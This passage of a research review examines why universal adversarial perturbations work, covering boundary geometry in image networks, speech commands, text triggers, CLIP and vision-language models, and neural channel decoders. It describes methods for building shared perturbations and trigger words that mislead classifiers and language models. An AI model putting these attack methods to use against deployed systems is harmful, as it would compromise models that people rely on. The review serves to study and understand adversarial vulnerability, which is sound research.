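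Some classes also appear easier to attack than others because of what they contain. Gupta and colleagues' class-specific perturbations had an average fooling rate of 46% on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and above 80% for 37. A class's rate on ResNet-18 differed from its rate on VGG-16 by 11 percentage points on average. The average difference would be about 21 points if the two networks' rates were unrelated and each followed a bell curve with VGG-16's spread.

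Adversarial training works partly by hiding features in the data. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations it added to the training images consisted mostly of low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary grew most at high frequencies. The training therefore changes the directions in which the boundary is close, rather than shifting the boundary uniformly. This complicates the finding of Gupta and colleagues that gradient-sign perturbations occupy a larger subspace after adversarial training, because the normals should have fewer directions available if high frequencies no longer matter. Both results can hold if the normals vary more within the low frequencies, but the distortion from taking signs is another possible explanation for the larger subspace.

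### How data and architecture combine

In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) proposed a formula for how data and architecture determine these directions. Let G be the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over random inputs and over untrained networks with the same architecture, and let S be the sum of xxᵀ over the training images x, which describes how the data vary. They argue that, early in training, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ changes in proportion to GSG.

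For fully connected networks, G is nearly the same in all directions, so the change follows S alone. They proved this for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and high-dimensional inputs, and proved the GSG form for a wide linear convolutional network with global average pooling. For other designs, the formula is a conjecture. Because G appears twice, a direction that the design suppresses changes very little even if the data vary strongly along it. For example, if G and S are both 1 along one direction, and G is 0.1 and S is 5 along another, then GSG is 1 along the first and 0.05 along the second.

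The formula does not contain the labels, so if it is right, the directions that images share early in training depend more on how photographs vary and which patterns the architecture passes on than on what separates the classes. This would limit how far class features can explain the shared directions, although Movahedi and colleagues expect the features that distinguish classes to matter more later in training.

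They tested the formula on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against everything else. Early in training, the gradient matrices of LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer grew more similar to GSG than to S. They also conjecture that directions with little weight in G stay almost unchanged throughout training. To test this, they trained networks on randomly labelled artificial data that varied mainly along those directions, and the gradient matrices changed very little. For these tests they removed the normalisation layers from the ResNet and the transformer, so the results may not hold exactly for the standard versions.

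## Tests in sound, text and current models

Almost all the measurements of boundary normals and curvature described so far come from convolutional image networks of the 2010s. If correlated boundaries are a general cause of universal perturbations, similar measurements should give similar results for other types of input and newer architectures. Many researchers have attacked such systems with universal perturbations, but few have examined the geometry of their decision boundaries.

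### Unrelated normals in the waveform

The most thorough test outside images uses spoken commands. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) used a small convolutional network that sorts short recordings into 12 classes: ten words such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". Each recording is a waveform of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed calculation turns the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each 20-millisecond frame, and then condenses the spectrogram into 99 × 40 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The network takes these coefficients as input.

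Ten runs of an audio version of the 2016 algorithm, with 1,200 recordings and an l2 limit of 0.1 on the waveform, produced ten vectors. On test recordings that the network had classified correctly, the vectors had an average fooling rate of 38%, and the best reached 46%. None is strictly a universal perturbation, because none changes most labels.

They then applied the 2016 singular-value test to the DeepFool perturbations of individual recordings. In the waveform, the singular values fell about as slowly as those of random noise, so the normals near different recordings look no more related than random vectors. This is one of the findings that would count against the first form of the hypothesis, since a single short vector still fools the network on more than a third of recordings.

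The result changed when they measured the same perturbations by their effect on the MFCCs, g(x + v) − g(x), where g computes the coefficients. The singular values now fell steeply, and about 150 singular vectors captured most of the variation. But random waveform noise also gave a steep fall after passing through g, while vectors drawn at random in MFCC space did not. So a steep fall can come from how a system processes its input, regardless of its decision boundaries.

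The two sets of directions did differ in their fooling rates. Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the span of the leading singular vectors and added them to the MFCCs of test recordings. They gave each vector a norm of 100, the typical size of the change their universal perturbations made to the MFCCs. With up to 100 singular vectors, vectors from the adversarial subspace had an average fooling rate of about 48%, compared with 17% for vectors from the subspace computed from noise. With 500 singular vectors, the adversarial rate fell to about 18%.

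They take this fall as a sign that the later singular vectors add no relevant information. Some fall would occur anyway, because going from 100 to 500 dimensions shrinks a random vector's typical component along any fixed direction by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The 48% is close to one half, the most that a random vector can achieve on average if each recording has a single flat boundary nearby. The results in the MFCC space therefore fit the first form of the hypothesis well. They do not show a practical attack on the audio, because a vector added to the MFCCs need not correspond to any quiet sound.

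### Why the representation matters

The difference is likely due to phase, the timing of a wave's peaks. A spectrogram keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its phase. Suppose strengthening a certain frequency moves every recording towards the boundary. This is one shared direction in the spectrogram. But in the waveform, the shortest way to strengthen the frequency is to add a wave whose peaks line up with those already in the recording, which come at different times in different recordings. These added waves can be perpendicular, like shifted stripes in an image, so the waveform normals can be unrelated even if the spectrogram normals are identical. By the chain rule, shared MFCC normals give shared waveform normals only if the Jacobian of g is similar across recordings.

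This leaves the question of how one fixed waveform can work on many recordings. Let a recording contain a frequency with strength a, and let the perturbation add the same frequency with strength b and a phase difference of θ. The combined energy is

a² + b² + 2ab cos θ.

The last term dominates the change when the perturbation is small, but it averages to zero over many recordings with different phases. The term b² is positive for every recording and is the same for v and −v. If b is more than twice a, the energy rises whatever the phase. So a fixed wave could push many recordings towards the boundary through a second-order effect. Speech would then be an example of shared curvature in the waveform and of shared normals in the MFCCs. This is a conjecture, because Vadillo and colleagues left measuring the curvature to future work.

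A negative result also depends on the choice of representation. Slowly falling singular values show that the normals are unrelated in the measured coordinates, but the same network's normals may be closely related a few processing steps later.

### Dominant classes in speech

In nine of the ten runs, the network labelled most of the fooled recordings "left" or "unknown", and in the tenth it labelled most of them "up". When Vadillo and colleagues prevented the algorithm from stepping towards "left", "unknown" dominated nine of ten new runs. When they excluded both classes, "up" dominated seven runs, "right" two and "go" one. The average fooling rate fell only from 38% to 34%, so several class directions work almost equally well.

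Vadillo and colleagues tested three explanations for this dominance. One, suggested in the 2016 paper, was that dominant classes occupy large regions of the input space. They drew one million random inputs, with each entry uniform between −1 and 1, and the network labelled all of them "silence", a class that never dominated. With 95% confidence, all the other classes together therefore fill less than about three millionths of the space. This refutes the explanation for the input space as a whole, but it has less bearing on the region around real recordings, because the random inputs are loud noise with a norm of about 73, more than 700 times the limit on the perturbations.

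Another explanation is that the perturbation itself resembles the dominant class. As the algorithm built a vector, the fooling rate rose with the network's confidence that the vector alone belonged to the dominant class (average correlation 0.79). Vadillo and colleagues then searched, without using the recordings, for vectors of norm at most 0.1 that maximised the network's confidence in a chosen class. The average fooling rate was 33% for the "left" vectors and 30% for the "unknown" vectors, while the averages for the other ten classes ranged from 17% to 26%. For every chosen class, the network assigned at least 83% of the fooled recordings to that class.

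Maximising confidence in v alone amounts to attacking one input, the all-zero waveform. A vector fitted to that input reached about six-sevenths of the fooling rate of vectors fitted to 1,200 recordings, which is strong evidence that the direction is shared. The ranking of the classes also partly predicts the results of the exclusion experiment. "Up" ranks third, behind "left" and "unknown", and it dominated most often when those two were excluded.

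Vadillo and colleagues perturbed the MFCCs with each of the first 50 adversarial singular vectors. For 84% of these vectors, at least half of the fooled recordings moved to "left" or "unknown", and for 62%, more than four-fifths did. Only 32% of the first 50 singular vectors computed from noise moved at least half of the fooled recordings to those two classes. The directions that many normals share therefore lead mainly to the dominant classes. This supports the view that the geometric and feature accounts describe the same directions, at least in one small network with 12 classes.

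### What a shared direction means in text

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Texts also differ in length, so one fixed vector can't be added to all of them. But a network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (Gao, 2019) adds one small vector v to the embedding of every token, which is the closest text method to the image case. In a text of n tokens, the whole perturbation is v repeated n times, so its norm is √n‖v‖. Such vectors caused misclassification with high probability, so a direction shared across texts can exist in the embedding space. However, the altered embeddings may not match any words, in which case the perturbed input cannot be written as text.

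*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) instead inserts the same real words into every text. The algorithm starts with random words, moves each word's embedding a step along the gradient of the loss, and replaces the result with the vocabulary word whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The paper tests this on news articles in four categories, using LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The table gives accuracy with the words placed at the start of each article.

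| Inserted words | Standard LSTM | LSTM that averages over all words | LSTM that reads in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

A network that gives every article the same label achieves 25% accuracy. Five random words lowered accuracy by only five points. The single word that halved the standard LSTM's accuracy was "abandonware", and the dominant class was science and technology in every run. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical words seldom occur in the other categories and so fool the network wherever they appear. This is a simple form of the feature account. The effect also depends on position. The standard LSTM's accuracy was 88.7% with one word at the end of the article and 92% with one in the middle.

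*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace et al., 2019) calls such insertions triggers. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, inserting a single word made the model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) explains that the search for triggers is first-order. If q is the gradient of the loss with respect to a trigger token's embedding, averaged over many texts, then replacing embedding e with e′ changes the average loss by roughly (e′ − e)·q. The algorithm picks the token with the best estimate.

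The average gradient q is the nearest equivalent in text to a shared normal. If the gradients of n texts each have length 1, q has length 1 when they all point the same way and 1/√n when they are mutually perpendicular. A trigger search that works quickly therefore suggests that the gradients agree, but the evidence is weak because replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and the linear estimate may be poor over that distance. A singular-value test on text would also need care, because all the perturbations change the same few inserted tokens and so lie in a common small subspace by construction.

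For text, *MINIMAL* (2021) parallels the class-likeness test on speech. It finds triggers without real data. It first generates "class impressions", texts that represent what the model has learned about a class, and then searches for words that change the model's answer on them.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a geometric explanation based on similarity of meaning rather than the orientation of a decision boundary. It conjectures that a trigger behaves like an embedding vector located among the texts it is meant to produce. The attack in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers* (Maimon, 2022) applies the same search procedure to every text but picks different meaning-preserving edits for each, so its success would not require a common direction.

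### Transformers and image-text encoders

Ye and colleagues found that vectors built for convolutional networks transfer poorly to vision transformers, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies with similar findings. Newer models can still be vulnerable to vectors designed for them. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues built universal perturbations for CLIP, a family of models that learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP encoder to process the image.

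The method searches for a vector that changes an image's embedding as much as possible when added to the image. It uses a collection of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, including convolutional networks and transformers, and at each step trains the vector against the few encoders it fools least. A single vector, under an l-infinity limit of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, worked on encoders outside the collection, on new datasets, and on image classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering. Vectors trained on larger collections transferred better.

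Testing a universal perturbation on different tasks can help explain why it works. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding z(x) with the embeddings of captions, one for each class. The boundary between captions with unit-length embeddings t_a and t_b is the set where z(x)·(t_a − t_b) = 0, so its normal in the image space points along J(x)ᵀ(t_a − t_b), where J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian. A new list of captions changes every boundary but not J(x). If one perturbation works for many lists and for tasks without classes, its effect probably comes more from image directions to which the encoder is sensitive for most images than from any particular set of class boundaries. Huang and colleagues optimise embeddings without using boundaries. Computing the normals for several lists of captions and comparing their leading singular vectors would test this explanation directly.

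Adversarial images also transfer between driving models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) placed adversarial posters on simulated bus shelters and billboards and tested three models. Posters made for one model were 73% to 91% as effective on the others, and transfer was strongest between models with CLIP-based encoders. Fernandez and colleagues write that the 2016 work revealed geometric properties common to the boundaries of deep networks, but they measured only the models' driving decisions. The posters are also a poor test of the explanation, because each one replaces part of the scene with arbitrary colours, and that change is too large for the boundary's shape near the original image to predict its effect. The same problem applies to *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026), in which changing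 7 of an image's 577 patches made a captioning model produce a chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases.

### Recent measurements of other kinds of geometry

Some recent studies of these models measure a different kind of geometry. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 2016 explanation based on shared normals as background, but analyses the weight matrices inside three vision-language models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. As an attack proceeds, the models' internal representations move towards the singular vectors that each matrix weakens most. An attack that encourages this movement degraded image descriptions more than six earlier methods did.

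Every image passes through the same weight matrices, so all images share these subspaces. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image, and two perturbations can lead into the same large subspace while pointing in unrelated directions. Their result therefore does not show that the images' boundaries are correlated.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) plots CLIP's features in two dimensions and describes attacked images as lying in "isolated local basins". Weak noise leaves the images in these basins, and strong noise moves them back towards the features of clean images. Isolated basins would suggest differences between images more than a shared direction, but a two-dimensional plot omits most of the feature space, so it cannot establish whether the basins are isolated.

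Direct measurements of boundaries still use much smaller models. Paiton and colleagues studied two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary far more than the choice between the two designs did. The 2017 curvature results may therefore not hold for models such as CLIP, which learn from captions instead of a fixed set of labels. A ResNet and a transformer trained the same way might have more similar boundaries than two ResNets trained differently.

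### Channel decoders

One test outside image recognition involves radio receivers. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can recover it from a noisy signal. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues attacked two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, by adding one fixed vector to every received signal.

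One of the vectors is computed directly from the gradients. Let q_i be the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss at signal i, and let β be an upper bound on how fast that gradient can change. Moving the signal by αu, where u is a unit vector, raises the loss by at least α(u·q_i) − βα²/2. With the best α for each signal, the guaranteed rise is (u·q_i)²/(2β). Its average is greatest when u is the leading eigenvector of the average of q_i q_iᵀ, which is the first principal component of the gradients. Because the square ignores the sign of u·q_i, the argument supports only a universal direction, and the sign of the step along it may differ between signals.

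The table gives the average number of blocks per decoding failure at the lowest noise level tested, for a code that encodes 60 message bits as 121 bits. A lower number means a more damaging attack.

| Perturbation | ECCT | CrossMPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Random vector | 3,600 | 3,800 |
| Universal, by gradient ascent | 200 | 510 |
| Universal, first principal component | 110 | 190 |
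| Separate for each signal, 20 gradient steps | 17 | 30 |

The principal component caused more errors than the vector found by gradient ascent for every code and noise level tested. On LeNet, by contrast, random vectors from the normal subspace were less effective than the optimised perturbation. The decoders therefore seem to fit the first form of the hypothesis better than image networks do, although a better optimiser might reverse the decoder result. The eigenvalues would show how strongly the gradients align, but the published results include only error rates.

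These effects are too large for the stated limit on the perturbation, a thousandth of the received signal's norm. For this code, the signal's norm is about 12.3 and the channel noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each entry, so the perturbation would shift the noise by only 0.024 standard deviations. Whatever the decoder, that shift can raise the failure rate from 9 in 100,000 blocks to at most about 10 in 100,000. A rise to one failure in 110 blocks would require a fixed vector with at least 5% of the signal's norm. The comparison between methods is still useful if they all used perturbations of the same length, but the absolute figures are not reliable evidence that tiny perturbations suffice.

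Lei and colleagues also tested the vector built for ECCT on other decoders. It reduced CrossMPT, another neural decoder, from 17,000 blocks per failure to 880, while a random vector reduced it to 3,800. The vector had much less effect on sum-product decoding, a conventional algorithm, which went from 15,000 to 11,000. All three decoders handle the same code and noise, so the task alone does not create the vulnerable direction. The two neural decoders probably acquired it through training or their similar designs.
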